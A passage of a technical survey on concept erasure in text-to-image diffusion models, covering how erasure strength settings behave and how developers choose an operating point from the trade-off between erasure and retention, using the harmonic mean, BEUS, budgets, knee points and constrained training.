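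More strength can also make erasure look slightly worse. On Ring-A-Bell, a fixed list of prompts designed to get around erasure, Liquid's detection rate rose from 1.05% at $\eta = 1$ to 4.21% at $\eta = 3$. Those percentages fit a set of 95 images, in which case the number detected rose from one to four.

### The all-or-nothing threshold

These sweeps re-run a method at each strength. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead took one finished edit and applied it by degrees. With $\theta^\dagger$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the weights after erasure, they built the models

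$$\theta^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^\dagger + \alpha\,\theta$$

which lie on a straight line from the original at $\alpha = 0$ to the full edit at $\alpha = 1$. For many concepts, the images along most of this line looked the same as the original model's. Then, at a value of $\alpha$ that differed from concept to concept, the target abruptly vanished. A classifier's accuracy on the target stayed near 100% over most of the range and fell to 0% at the transition.

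For some methods $\alpha$ is the strength setting itself. Suppose a layer's output comes from a matrix $M$ and an editor projects out the direction $s$, giving $(I - ss^\top)M$. Mixing the two matrices gives

$$(1-\alpha)M + \alpha(I - ss^\top)M = (I - \alpha\, ss^\top)M$$

which is steering without clipping at $\beta = \alpha$. UCE with a single target of length one and no preserve list works the same way. Its solution simplifies to

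$$W = W^o\Big(I + \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,(c^* - c)\,c^\top\Big)$$

so raising the erase weight $a$ moves the matrix along a straight line, and $a/(a+\lambda)$ plays the part of $\alpha$. If a concept's threshold lay at 0.8, UCE with $a = 1$ would appear to do nothing at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the fraction is 0.67, and to work perfectly at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it is 0.91.

Lee and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models, so it remains open how sharp the threshold is for closed-form edits. Their test bed may also make sharp transitions more likely. They used a copy of Stable Diffusion tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects, and it draws them correctly more than 98% of the time, so every concept starts out strong and easy to recognise. A yes-or-no classifier can also make a gradual change look like a jump, though here the images themselves changed just as abruptly.

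Averaging could explain the smooth decline of Snoopy in the other sweeps. If each combination of prompt and seed has its own threshold, and those thresholds are spread over a range of strengths, the average score falls smoothly even though hardly any single image is half erased. None of these studies plotted individual images to test this.

Some abrupt drops remain even after averaging. On SANA, *CASteer* left the chihuahua score almost unchanged at $\beta = 1$ (75.6, against 76.4 unedited) but reduced it to the floor at $\beta = 2$ (49.5). Another sweep in the same paper shows the same abrupt drop for horses, from 70.8 to 52.2. That sweep is labeled Stable Diffusion XL, but its baseline scores match SANA's. Snoopy's score on SANA fell more gradually, from 79.7 unedited to 60.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 46.0 at $\beta = 2$.

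### Why a coarse grid can miss the best setting

The SANA sweep tried only whole-number values of $\beta$. Between $\beta = 1$ and 2, chihuahuas vanished, the dog score fell from 67.4 to 59.9, and the FID for dogs rose from 49.4 to 143.6. The sweep doesn't show whether a value in between, such as 1.3, would have removed chihuahuas and spared most of the dogs. A line drawn between the two points would suggest a half-erased chihuahua at 1.5, but the model may not produce one.

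When a sweep shows a target intact at one setting and gone at the next, the threshold lies somewhere between them. Choosing the upper setting can overshoot it by almost a full step, and the excess strength damages every neighbouring concept. Testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining interval locates the threshold to within a sixteenth of the original gap in four extra runs. Neighbouring concepts also degrade abruptly, so they need the same finer testing. On Stable Diffusion XL, a grid of 1, 3 and 5 would have shown intact cows at 1 and almost none at 3, and would have missed the good settings around 1.5 and 2.

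A single measurement can also be wrong. In *MidSteer*'s results for erasing Snoopy from SANA, the FID for SpongeBob is 19.3 at strength 2, 200.5 at strength 3 and 29.0 at strength 4. The spike looks like a fault in one run, but the results at strengths 2 and 3 alone would suggest that the images degrade abruptly.

### The same setting on different concepts

If thresholds differ between concepts, the best settings should too. The clearest evidence comes from methods that tune settings separately for each concept. Kim and colleagues used validation prompts to tune the two settings of their sparse autoencoder for each object.

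| Object | Features suppressed | Multiplier $\gamma_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 | −0.1 |
| Fishes | 1 | −0.1 |
| Birds | 3 | −0.25 |
| Humans | 4 | −0.25 |
| Sandwiches | 3 | −0.5 |
| Horses | 3 | −0.75 |
| Rabbits | 2 | −1 |
| Flame | 3 | −5 |
| Jellyfish | 1 | −10 |

The multipliers vary by a factor of 100, and similar objects can need different multipliers, such as −0.1 for cats and −1 for rabbits. For artistic styles, one feature and a multiplier of −0.1 worked for all 50.

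Part of this spread probably comes from differences in the features' scales, because the edit multiplies each feature by its average strength on the target as well as by $\gamma_c$. A feature with an average of 0.1 and a multiplier of −10 and a feature with an average of 10 and a multiplier of −0.1 both get a factor of −1. So jellyfish may not be a hundred times harder to erase than cats. Even so, a multiplier that works for cats could leave jellyfish in place.

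Training length varies as well. Lee and colleagues erased six concepts in a row with Concept Ablation, checking every 100 steps and stopping once the target was gone from 99% of validation images. The concepts took 400, 300, 500, 100, 600 and 200 steps. Each run started from a model that the previous ones had already altered, so the differences may not be due to the concepts alone, but a fixed schedule of 300 steps would have been too short for three of them and too long for two.

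When a method uses the same default strength for every concept, the outcome varies by concept. At $\beta = 2$, *RASteer* reduced CLIP's recognition of Rembrandt's style to 2.9%, but Van Gogh's only to 32.9% and Picasso's to 36.7%. On Liquid at $\eta = 2$, Shakibania and colleagues cut detections of the Coca-Cola brand from 94.6% to 5.2%, but gory content only from 87.7% to 39.1%. In *SHIFT*, $\gamma = 30$ roughly halved the share of images with hats, from 90.0% to 47.8%, but cut smiles by only a third, from 71.8% to 47.4%. The effect on all of the small objects also grew faster as $\gamma$ rose. Raising it from 10 to 20 cut the share of images with glasses by 7 percentage points, and raising it from 20 to 30 cut the share by another 27.

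The words that define the target can matter more than the strength. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid to erase the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", 5.2% of images still showed the brand. When they used a longer description of the white script on a red background, 54.5% did. On Emu3-Gen, the figures were 4.1% with the short phrase and 91.2% with the long description. For nudity, the long description worked better, leaving 4.8% on Emu3-Gen compared with 27.8% for the short phrase. When erasure is weak, the cause may be the wording of the target rather than a low $\eta$.

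### When many concepts go at once

A setting that works for one concept often fails when several are erased together. Shakibania and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 10 on Janus-Pro, trained a separate add-on for each of several object classes, and merged the add-ons. Detection of the erased classes averaged 0% with one or two classes, 12.2% with three, 25.1% with four and 47.6% with five. FID hardly changed, but the score on GenEval, a test of composition, fell from 79.4 to about 74 or 75.

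The all-or-nothing threshold may explain this. A plain average of $n$ edited models gives each edit a weight of $1/n$, so a concept with a threshold of 0.4 stays erased when two models are merged (weight 0.5) but comes back when three are merged (weight 0.33). Lee and colleagues point out that, in general, merging has to keep every concept above its own threshold. Whether this happened on Janus-Pro is unknown, because the merging there may not have been a plain average.

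Results for other methods are mixed. Wu and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, each time at default settings. Under ESD-u, the erasure of Snoopy got weaker as targets were added, with recognition rising from 32.1% to 47.1% and then 50.0%, while recognition of Pikachu, which they wanted to keep, fell from 80.4% to 73.3% and then 41.2%. *RASteer* kept recognition of Pikachu above 99% and of Snoopy below 14% throughout, but recognition of Mickey rose from 20.4% with two targets to 34.2% with three.

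With closed-form edits, adding targets changes the strength even if nobody touches a weight. The sum over targets grows with each new concept while $\lambda$ stays where it was. Take 50 targets with embeddings of length one, any two of which have a dot product of 0.6. Let every destination be the zero vector, with an empty preserve list, $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The matrix $\sum c_i c_i^\top$ then has an eigenvalue of $1 + 49 \times 0.6 = 30.4$ along the direction that all the targets share, and $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ along each direction that tells them apart. The edit removes a fraction

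$$\frac{g}{g + \lambda}$$

of the layer's response along a direction with eigenvalue $g$. That is 98% of what the targets have in common and 44% of what distinguishes them, compared with 67% for a single target. A neighbour that overlaps each target by 0.6 now shifts by 0.76 of its length, up from 0.4. The edit has become too strong for the neighbours and, in the directions specific to each target, too weak.

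Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, describe the same two failures in practice. When they increased the number of concepts to erase from Stable Diffusion from 1 to 50, the existing methods ESD, UCE, RECE and MACE either failed to remove some targets or degraded the images. They attribute this to conflicting weight updates. Their own method computes a penalty from the targets. The penalty grows along directions where the targets concentrate, and a damping step keeps heavily overlapping directions from dominating it. They report erasing up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method at acceptable quality, and erasing 50 concepts in 120 seconds.

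Requests that arrive one after another are harder still. Lee and colleagues used Concept Ablation to remove 12 styles or 12 objects in sequence, starting each time from the last edited model. The targets stayed erased, but the model lost unrelated concepts and in the end could not draw anything meaningful. Removing all the concepts so far in one joint run from the original weights kept far more. The difference lay in how far the weights had moved. To second order, the change in the loss $L$ on retained concepts obeys

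$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta^\dagger)| \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta^\dagger)\rVert\,\lVert\theta - \theta^\dagger\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta - \theta^\dagger\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the original weights. A model that stays close to the original can lose only a little. The distance grew quickly in sequential runs and hardly at all in joint ones. Extra training does not explain the gap, since after six concepts both had used 2,100 steps and the sequential model had still drifted much further. Penalising the size of each update, or updating only the most relevant weights, reduced the drift and preserved more. The joint run has a cost of its own, because each new request means erasing all the earlier concepts again.

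Steering at run time doesn't change the weights, so edits don't accumulate there, but the steering directions for different concepts can still interfere with each other. Konovalova and colleagues suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content in one model by adding seven steering directions together, each scaled by its similarity to the prompt. With $\gamma$ set to 225 for all seven, the rate of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. Violent content dropped to about a fifth of its original rate, but sexual content dropped only to about two fifths. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell by 0.84 points, about ten times the loss from suppressing nudity alone at the same $\gamma$.

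## How is a setting picked from the trade-off curve?

A sweep gives a developer erasure and retention scores for each setting tried. The developer then chooses an operating point, meaning the setting actually used and its measured scores. Any setting that another beats on both measures can be discarded. The remaining settings form the Pareto front, where any gain in erasure lowers retention. Choosing among them means deciding how much retention to give up for a given gain in erasure. Developers rarely state this amount, but every selection rule implies one.

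### Choosing by hand

The simplest rule is to try a few settings, compare the scores and choose one. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports the sweep. Its closed-form method, OCE, rotates the cross-attention key matrix instead of adding a correction to it. A rotation preserves the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them, which Sun and colleagues argue protects general image quality. The edit is controlled by the weights $\lambda_e$ for erasure, $\lambda_0$ for general vocabulary and $\lambda_r$ for neighbour concepts, and, as in UCE, only the ratios between them affect the result.

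They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated about 500 images of those people and 500 images of 100 other celebrities. They then used a face-recognition program to identify the person in each image. These are the results for four values of $\lambda_e$, with $\lambda_0 = 50$ and $\lambda_r = 3$. FID here measures how far the edited model's images are from the original model's images on ordinary captions.

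| $\lambda_e$ | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.17 | 97.51 | – |
| 600 | 7.70 | 93.48 | 17.61 |
| 900 | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 |
| 1000 | 2.85 | 93.25 | 19.01 |
| 1200 | 2.03 | 89.73 | 19.69 |

They chose 900 "to achieve a balanced trade-off" but didn't define balance. The choice looks reasonable, but it doesn't transfer to other tasks. They used 1,500 for ten celebrities, 1,200 for fifty, 1,000 for single objects and 500 for artistic styles. They also varied one weight at a time around the chosen setting, so they didn't test combinations such as $\lambda_e = 1000$ with a higher $\lambda_r$.

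With 500 images per group, the standard error at 900 is about 0.8 percentage points for the erased celebrities and 1.0 for the others. The sweep therefore shows that 600 leaks more than 900 and that 1200 does more damage than 900, but it can't reliably distinguish 900 from 1000.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues tuned the weight on their test set, since the scores for 900 in the sweep also appear in the main comparison with other methods. They ran the competing methods at default settings. On their combined score, OCE at 900 beats its closest rival, a closed-form method called SPEED, by 95.48 to 93.72. At 600 or 1200, OCE would have scored 92.89 or 93.67 and come second.

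Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, avoid this by tuning on separate concepts. They fine-tune the key and value matrices under two limits. The push limit, $m_{\text{push}}$, caps the cosine similarity between the target's new key or value and its old one. The pull limit makes the target keep at least a set fraction of its original similarity to a broader concept, such as "person" for a celebrity. They tried 30 combinations of the pull limit and a preservation weight on four celebrities to erase and eight to preserve, none of whom appear in the final test. They picked a Pareto-optimal combination with a pull limit of 40% and also used it for styles, characters and nudity. A grid of that size can easily contain several Pareto-optimal combinations, so Pareto optimality alone may not settle the choice.

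They leave $m_{\text{push}}$ open and report results over a range of values, so each method with a strength setting appears as a curve instead of a point. This makes the comparison fairer, since no method wins just because its rival was badly tuned. But whoever deploys the model still has to choose an operating point.

### The largest stable value

Another rule is to raise the strength until something visibly breaks, then lower it. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) used this rule for a method that runs during generation, on top of other erasure methods. Over a range of denoising steps, the method estimates the finished image, measures its CLIP similarity to the target concept and to the user's prompt, and nudges the half-finished image away from the target and toward the prompt. Two scales set the size of these nudges, which the method repeats three times per step.

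Ahn and colleagues used SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embeddings, as the base method and raised the two scales together from 6 and 3 to 18 and 9. Nudity fell from 11.8% to 8.6% of images on I2P, and it also fell on four lists of adversarial prompts. FID improved slightly, from 20.78 to 20.41, and so did the CLIP score, from 30.42 to 31.04. Although every measure favoured the highest scales, they chose 10 and 5, which they call "the largest empirically stable values", because larger scales sometimes produced visible artifacts and could destabilise the optimisation.

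The artifacts evidently did not show up in the average scores. The CLIP score is a particularly weak check here because the method directly increases the image-prompt similarity that the score measures. The paper also acknowledges that small perturbations can lower the CLIP similarity to the target without visibly changing the image. A person looking at the images was probably a better judge, but the rule depends on who looks, how many images they see, and what they count as a defect.

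The scores in this sweep are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At scales of 10 and 5, they nearly match those the main comparison reports for SAFREE without the new method. The sweep's scores are safer to read as a trend than as exact levels.

Running time and image distortion can also affect a setting chosen by hand. Going from three nudges per step to seven cut the success rate on one list of adversarial prompts from 36.0% to 26.7% and improved FID. Ahn and colleagues kept three because more nudges take longer, and they say this is not optimal. Applying the nudges from an earlier, noisier stage of generation cut nudity on I2P from 10.6% to 6.6%, but badly distorted some images. They attribute much of that drop to the distortion, which made images harder to recognise.

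### The best combined score

A combined score turns each setting into one number, and the developer takes the highest. The most common choice is the harmonic mean. Write $E$ for erasure (one minus the share of target images in which a classifier still finds the target) and $R$ for retention (the share of other images it recognises correctly). Then

$$H = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{R}} = \frac{2ER}{E+R}$$

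The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. In Sun and colleagues' celebrity test, the unedited model has $E = 0.83\%$ and $R = 97.51\%$. The ordinary average of these is 49, while the harmonic mean is 1.65.

On the OCE sweep, the harmonic mean of erasure $E$ and retention $R$ is 92.89 at $\lambda_e = 600$, 95.48 at 900, 95.16 at 1000 and 93.67 at 1200. It is highest at 900, which is also the value chosen by hand. The derivatives show that one percentage point of erasure raises the score as much as $(R/E)^2$ points of retention, which is 0.96 points at $\lambda_e = 900$. Going up to 1000 gains 0.59 points of erasure and loses 1.17 of retention, so the score falls. When both numbers are high, one leaked image of an erased celebrity lowers the harmonic mean about as much as one spoiled image of somebody else.

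The harmonic mean also depends on what counts as retention. When Sun and colleagues erased ten celebrities, RECE scored 88.91 and Concept Ablation scored 80.38. But RECE's FID on ordinary captions was 90.38, compared with 11.28 for Concept Ablation, so RECE had badly damaged the rest of the model. The harmonic mean didn't include that damage because $R$ covered only other celebrities. Similarly, lowering $\lambda_0$ in OCE from 50 to 20 barely changes the harmonic mean, from 95.48 to 95.46, but raises FID from 18.33 to 21.05.

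*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the harmonic mean to three terms by adding how well the erasure carries over to synonyms of the target. Two of the three terms then measure erasure, so the score favours stronger edits. The paper also computes a second version that measures retention on neighbour concepts instead of unrelated ones.

Retention often comes as an FID, which has no upper limit and improves as it falls, so it can't go straight into a harmonic mean. Saha and colleagues convert it first. Their Balanced Erasure Utility Score, BEUS, is the harmonic mean of

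$$\text{ASR}_{\text{sc}} = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}}{100} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FID}_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}$$

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Saha and colleagues prove that the score rises whenever ASR or FID falls while the other stays the same. In their full evaluation, ASR is an average over several tests, including attacks on the edited model.

In practice BEUS uses only part of its nominal range, which runs to 1. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.23 in Saha and colleagues' tests. With natural logarithms, that gives $\text{FID}_{\text{sc}} = 0.27$, so an edit that removed the target completely and left FID unchanged would score only 0.42. The unedited model produced nudity for 65% of the direct prompts and scores 0.30. UCE produced it for 23% and scores 0.40, while Saha and colleagues' own method produced it for 2% and scores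 0.42. The difference between 23% and 2% becomes only about 0.03 in BEUS.

The exchange rate in BEUS is also easy to miss. One point of FID is worth

$$\frac{100\,\text{ASR}_{\text{sc}}^2}{1+\text{FID}}$$

percentage points of ASR. At OCE's chosen setting that comes to 4.8 points. Applied to the four OCE settings, with recognition of the erased celebrities as the ASR, BEUS is 0.399, 0.400, 0.398 and 0.396. The highest value is again at 900, but the whole sweep spans 0.004, and anyone rounding to two decimals would see no difference between them. The rate also changes with the starting point. At an ASR of 50% and the same FID, one point of FID is worth only 1.3 points of ASR. For each point of erasure gained, the score therefore tolerates a rise in FID of about 0.77 in a poor edit like that, but only about 0.21 at OCE's setting.

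### A fixed budget

A developer using a budget limits one measure and optimises the other. With a leakage budget, the developer considers only settings that leak less than, say, 3%, and picks the one with the best retention. With a damage budget, the developer sets a minimum for retention and picks the strongest erasure that meets it. Lee and colleagues' stopping rule for Concept Ablation ended training once the target had disappeared from 99% of validation images, which amounts to a leakage budget of 1%.

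In the OCE sweep, only the settings 1000 and 1200 meet a leakage budget of 3%, and 1000 has the better retention. Only 900 meets a requirement that the model still draw at least 94% of the other celebrities correctly. A lawyer or a safety team can discuss a budget without knowing about FID, which they couldn't do with a combined score.

The drawback of the budget rule is that it ignores any further reduction in leakage below the limit. Suppose the leakage budget were 7%, and the developer also considered $\lambda_r = 5$, which in Sun and colleagues' test left 6.52% of the erased celebrities recognisable and 94.49% of the others. Its retention is only 0.07 points higher than the chosen setting's, a difference far smaller than the noise, but the budget rule would select it even though it leaks almost twice as much.

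Measurement error matters more for a budget than for the other rules, because the limit applies to the true rate and the developer can only estimate that rate from a sample. The 2.85% measured at $\lambda_e = 1000$ is compatible with a true rate of about 4.7%. A developer with 500 test images could allow at most eight leaks, or 1.6%, to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 3%. None of the four OCE settings passes that test. A developer with a strict budget therefore needs either a stronger setting than the measured average suggests or many more test images.

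Zhang and colleagues put a budget into the form of a score. Their Boundary Controlled Trade-off Score is

$$\text{BCTS} = \min\left(\frac{S}{\tau_c},\,1\right)\times(1 - D)$$

where $S$ is how strongly the edit suppresses the target, $D$ is the damage to other concepts and $\tau_c$ is a threshold for the target concept $c$. Below the threshold, more suppression raises the score in proportion. Above it, only damage matters. This softens the cliff, since a setting just short of the threshold loses a little instead of being ruled out. On the OCE sweep, with $D$ as the share of other celebrities the program no longer recognises, BCTS is highest at 900 for every possible threshold, because 900 has the best retention of the four.

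Zhang and colleagues used BCTS to choose an anchor, the concept to which an edit redirects the target, rather than a strength, but changing the anchor had a similar effect to changing the strength. With the method and its settings fixed, anchors that overlapped the target gave the weakest suppression and little damage, while unrelated anchors gave stronger suppression and the most damage. Anchors of the same kind as the target, but with clearly different defining features, had the best average score over ten targets. A sweep over strength may therefore contain no good setting if the anchor is poor.

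### The knee point

Unlike a budget, which needs a number from outside the curve, the knee point comes from the curve's own shape. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) describes a knee as the point where the expected gain in performance no longer justifies changing a parameter further. In concept erasure, it is the setting beyond which further erasure reduces retention disproportionately. "Knee" applies to a curve that bends downward, such as erasure plotted against damage. If the vertical axis shows leakage instead, the same point is called an "elbow".

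*Finding a “Kneedle” in a Haystack* (Satopa, Albrecht and colleagues, 2011) introduced Kneedle, the usual reference for finding a knee automatically. The algorithm comes from computer systems research. Erasure researchers do not appear to use knee detectors, so the rule is borrowed from outside the field. In its simplest form, the rule has four steps.

1. Drop the dominated settings and put the rest in order of damage $D$.
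2. Rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, with $x = (D - D_{\min})/(D_{\max} - D_{\min})$ for damage and $y = (E - E_{\min})/(E_{\max} - E_{\min})$ for erasure.
3. Draw the chord, a straight line from the weakest setting at (0, 0) to the strongest at (1, 1).
4. Take the setting farthest above the chord. Its distance is $(y - x)/\sqrt{2}$, so it is enough to find the largest $y - x$.

Here is the calculation for the OCE sweep with FID as the damage.

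| $\lambda_e$ | FID | Erasure $E$ (%) | $x$ | $y$ | $y - x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 17.61 | 92.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 18.33 | 96.56 | 0.346 | 0.751 | 0.405 |
| 1000 | 19.01 | 97.15 | 0.673 | 0.855 | 0.182 |
| 1200 | 19.69 | 97.97 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The knee of the trade-off curve is at 900, the setting Sun and colleagues chose by eye. Going from 600 to 900 achieves three quarters of the possible erasure and causes a third of the possible damage.

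If damage is instead the share of other celebrities that the program no longer recognises, the setting 600 drops out because 900 is better on both measures. Of the remaining three, 1000 has $x = 0.249$ and $y = 0.418$, so it lies 0.169 above the chord and becomes the knee. This result is weak because, with three settings, only the middle one can be the knee, and it will be whenever it lies above the chord.

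The knee calculation contains an exchange rate between, say, FID points and percentage points of leakage, although its attraction is that nobody has to state one. Maximising $y - x$ treats the full range of damage in the sweep as worth the full range of erasure. In the FID example, 2.08 points of FID count as much as 5.67 points of erasure, a rate of 2.7 points of erasure per point of FID. BEUS gives a rate of 4.8 at the same setting. Rescaling has no effect on the answer, because stretching an axis multiplies every setting's distance from the chord by the same factor. The rate depends on the end points of the sweep, which the developer chose before seeing any results.

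### Where the knee fails

Changing the end points can therefore move the knee. With retention as the measure, if the developer adds the unedited model to the OCE sweep as the setting $\lambda_e = 0$, the edited models stay the same but the damage and erasure ranges both grow. The knee then moves from 1000 to 900, where $y - x$ is now 0.588 against 0.444.

The knee also depends on where the sweep starts when the sweep is denser. In *CASteer*'s results for erasing horses from Stable Diffusion XL, with the loss in the cow score as damage, the settings above $\beta = 3$ are dominated. The knee is at $\beta = 2$ if the sweep starts at $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 1.5$ if it starts at the unedited model. Both settings are sensible, and they almost tie in the first case, but readers couldn't see the difference if a paper reported only the knee.

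The knee also depends on which settings are tried. If Sun and colleagues had tried only 600, 1000 and 1200, the knee on FID would have been 1000. If the developer instead uses all eight settings in their ablation, including those that varied $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_r$, and goes back to measuring damage on other celebrities, the knee moves away from 1000 again. The original setting then ties exactly with the $\lambda_0 = 20$ setting, whose FID was 2.7 points worse. The rule gives no reason to prefer either, because the damage measure leaves out FID.

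Some curves have no knee. If the sweep had started at 900, with FID as the damage, the setting 1000 would have $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.418$. This point is below the chord, so FID rises more per point of erasure at first than later, and the chord rule cannot be used to pick an interior setting. A nearly straight curve is almost as bad, since noise in the scores determines which setting is farthest from the chord.

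The full Kneedle algorithm smooths the curve and looks for a peak in $y - x$. To avoid false knees, it accepts the peak only if the difference later falls far enough below it. With $n$ settings, the required drop is $S/(n-1)$, where $S$ is a sensitivity parameter. *Parameter Examples*, a documentation page for the Python implementation kneed, describes $S$ as roughly the number of flat points to expect before declaring a knee. Raising $S$ makes detection later and more conservative.

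Kneedle can run on the OCE sweep without smoothing, since four points are hardly enough to smooth. With FID as the damage and $S = 1$, the required drop is 0.333. The difference falls from 0.405 at 900 to 0 at 1200, so Kneedle accepts 900. At $S = 3$ the required drop is 1, and it finds no knee. With recognition of other celebrities as the damage and only three settings left, the required drop at $S = 1$ is 0.5. The difference peaks at 0.169, so Kneedle rejects 1000, which the plain chord rule selected. The safeguard works as intended, but someone still has to pick $S$, which replaces the unstated exchange rate. A sweep with a dozen or more settings makes the outcome less sensitive to $S$.

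The most serious limitation is that the knee depends only on the shape of the curve. If erasing a cartoon dog and erasing sexual images of real people produced identical curves, the rule would accept the same rate of leaks for both, which few people would find acceptable.

A developer can also weigh the harm of each kind of error directly. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests for erased celebrities and for other celebrities, and let $w$ be how many times worse it is to produce an erased person (a leak) than to spoil a picture of somebody else. Moving from $\lambda_e = 900$ to 1000 removes 0.59 leaks per hundred requests for erased celebrities and spoils 1.17 more pictures per hundred requests for the others, so it is worthwhile if $w$ is above 2. Moving on to 1200 removes another 0.82 leaks and spoils 3.52 more pictures, which is worthwhile only if $w$ is above 4.3. A developer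 who thinks a leak is ten times worse should choose 1200, or extend the sweep beyond it, regardless of where the knee is.

The mix of requests matters as much as the harm. If only one celebrity request in a hundred names an erased person, requests where erasure could spoil a picture outnumber those that could leak an erased person by 99 to 1, and the break-even value for going from 900 to 1000 rises from 2 to about 196. If most requests come from people trying to recover the erased celebrities, the break-even value falls well below 2. The developer has to supply both the mix of requests and the harm, because the trade-off curve includes neither.

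## Can a method set its own strength?

The selection rules described so far all sweep over a range of strengths and pick one, which then applies to every prompt. Some newer methods instead let an algorithm adjust the strength during training, for each prompt, or for each denoising step. A person still has to choose a threshold, but a threshold can be easier to choose well than a raw strength.

### Constrained training

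Many fine-tuning methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses, $L_{er} + \lambda L_{pr}$. The erasure loss $L_{er}$ is high while the model still makes the target, and the preservation loss $L_{pr}$ rises as the rest of the model drifts. The developer fixes the weight $\lambda$ in advance. Constrained training replaces the weight with a limit $b$ on one of the losses:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{er}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{pr}(\theta) \le b$$

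The usual way to solve this is through the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{er}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{pr}(\theta) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training alternates between updating the model's weights $\theta$ to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and adjusting $\lambda$. The adjustment raises $\lambda$ if the preservation loss is above $b$ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the loss is below $b$.

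A toy problem with one parameter, $\theta$, shows how a limit $b$ on the damage $L_{pr}$ can carry over from one concept to another when a fixed weight $\lambda$ does not. Let $L_{er} = (\theta - 1)^2$, $L_{pr} = \theta^2$ and $b = 0.25$. The best allowed value is $\theta = 0.5$, and $\lambda$ settles at 1. For a second concept whose erasure loss is four times as steep, $L_{er} = 4(\theta-1)^2$, the same limit again gives $\theta = 0.5$, but with $\lambda = 4$. A developer who kept $\lambda = 1$ from the first concept would end at $\theta = 0.8$, where the damage is 0.64 instead of 0.25.

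*Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Z-Image Turbo, a generator that processes text and image with the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning of those shared weights turned its pictures into noise, so the researchers train a small add-on that acts only on the text. Their erasure loss combines ESD's negative-guidance target, at $\eta = 2$, with a penalty on attention to the target's name.

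They limit the damage per training step. A step with learning rate $r$ moves the weights by $-r\,d$, where $d$ is the update direction, and so changes the preservation loss by about $-r\,\nabla L_{pr} \cdot d$. Requiring $\nabla L_{pr} \cdot d \ge -\varepsilon$ therefore lets that loss rise by at most about $r\varepsilon$ per step. The best direction under this limit is

$$d = \nabla L_{er} + \lambda \nabla L_{pr}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla L_{er}\cdot\nabla L_{pr} - \varepsilon}{\lVert\nabla L_{pr}\rVert^2}\right)$$

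If the two gradients do not conflict, $\lambda$ is zero and the step uses the erasure gradient alone. If they do, $\lambda$ adds just enough of the preservation gradient to stay within the limit. Computing both gradients separately would double the computation, so the algorithm instead tracks the preservation loss and increases $\lambda$ when the loss has risen too fast. At the published learning rates (0.001 for the model and 0.1 for $\lambda$) and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a rise of 0.0001 in one step increases $\lambda$ by about 0.01. Over 1,000 steps the preservation loss should rise by no more than about 0.001, although this estimate omits a second-order term and assumes that $\lambda$ takes its exact value at every step.

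On the I2P prompts, the method cut nudity detections from 649 to 161, while FID rose only from 26.33 to 26.46. UCE left 157 detections but raised FID to 38.38. Without the preservation loss, the method left 148 detections at an FID of 30.04. These comparisons show that preservation matters, but isolating the benefit of a moving weight would require a comparison with the best fixed weight.

### What Pareto stationarity does not promise

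Jiang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the weights improves both losses at once. This is much weaker than a guarantee of a good operating point.

The proof assumes learning rates that shrink toward zero, but the runs kept them fixed for 1,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that small fixed rates keep the model close to the Pareto front. Their bound on the remaining error has a term proportional to the learning rate for $\lambda$, which is 0.1, and an unspecified constant, so it does not show how close. The theorem also applies to the best step in a run, which may not be the last.

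More importantly, a Pareto-stationary setting need not be useful. The unedited model is Pareto-stationary too, because its preservation loss is already zero and cannot improve. The theorem also covers only the two training losses, which are proxies for what a user would notice. When Jiang and colleagues erased ten objects, such as churches and pizzas, a CLIP-based score for the targets fell from 24.7 to 23.1, but the score for concepts that should have survived fell more, from 32.1 to 28.9. The method did much better on artistic styles, where the score for the targets fell from 33.6 to 26.1 and the score for the others fell only from 27.6 to 26.9.

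Choosing the strength now means choosing the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which they set by type of concept, using 0.001 for nudity, violence and artistic styles, and 0.01 for objects, abstract ideas and celebrities. They say that $\varepsilon$ needs no fine tuning within a moderate range, and they report that as it rises, erasure steadily strengthens and preservation weakens. Its effect is therefore predictable, but $\varepsilon$ still has to be chosen, and $\eta$ is also still fixed by hand.

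### A limit on the target instead

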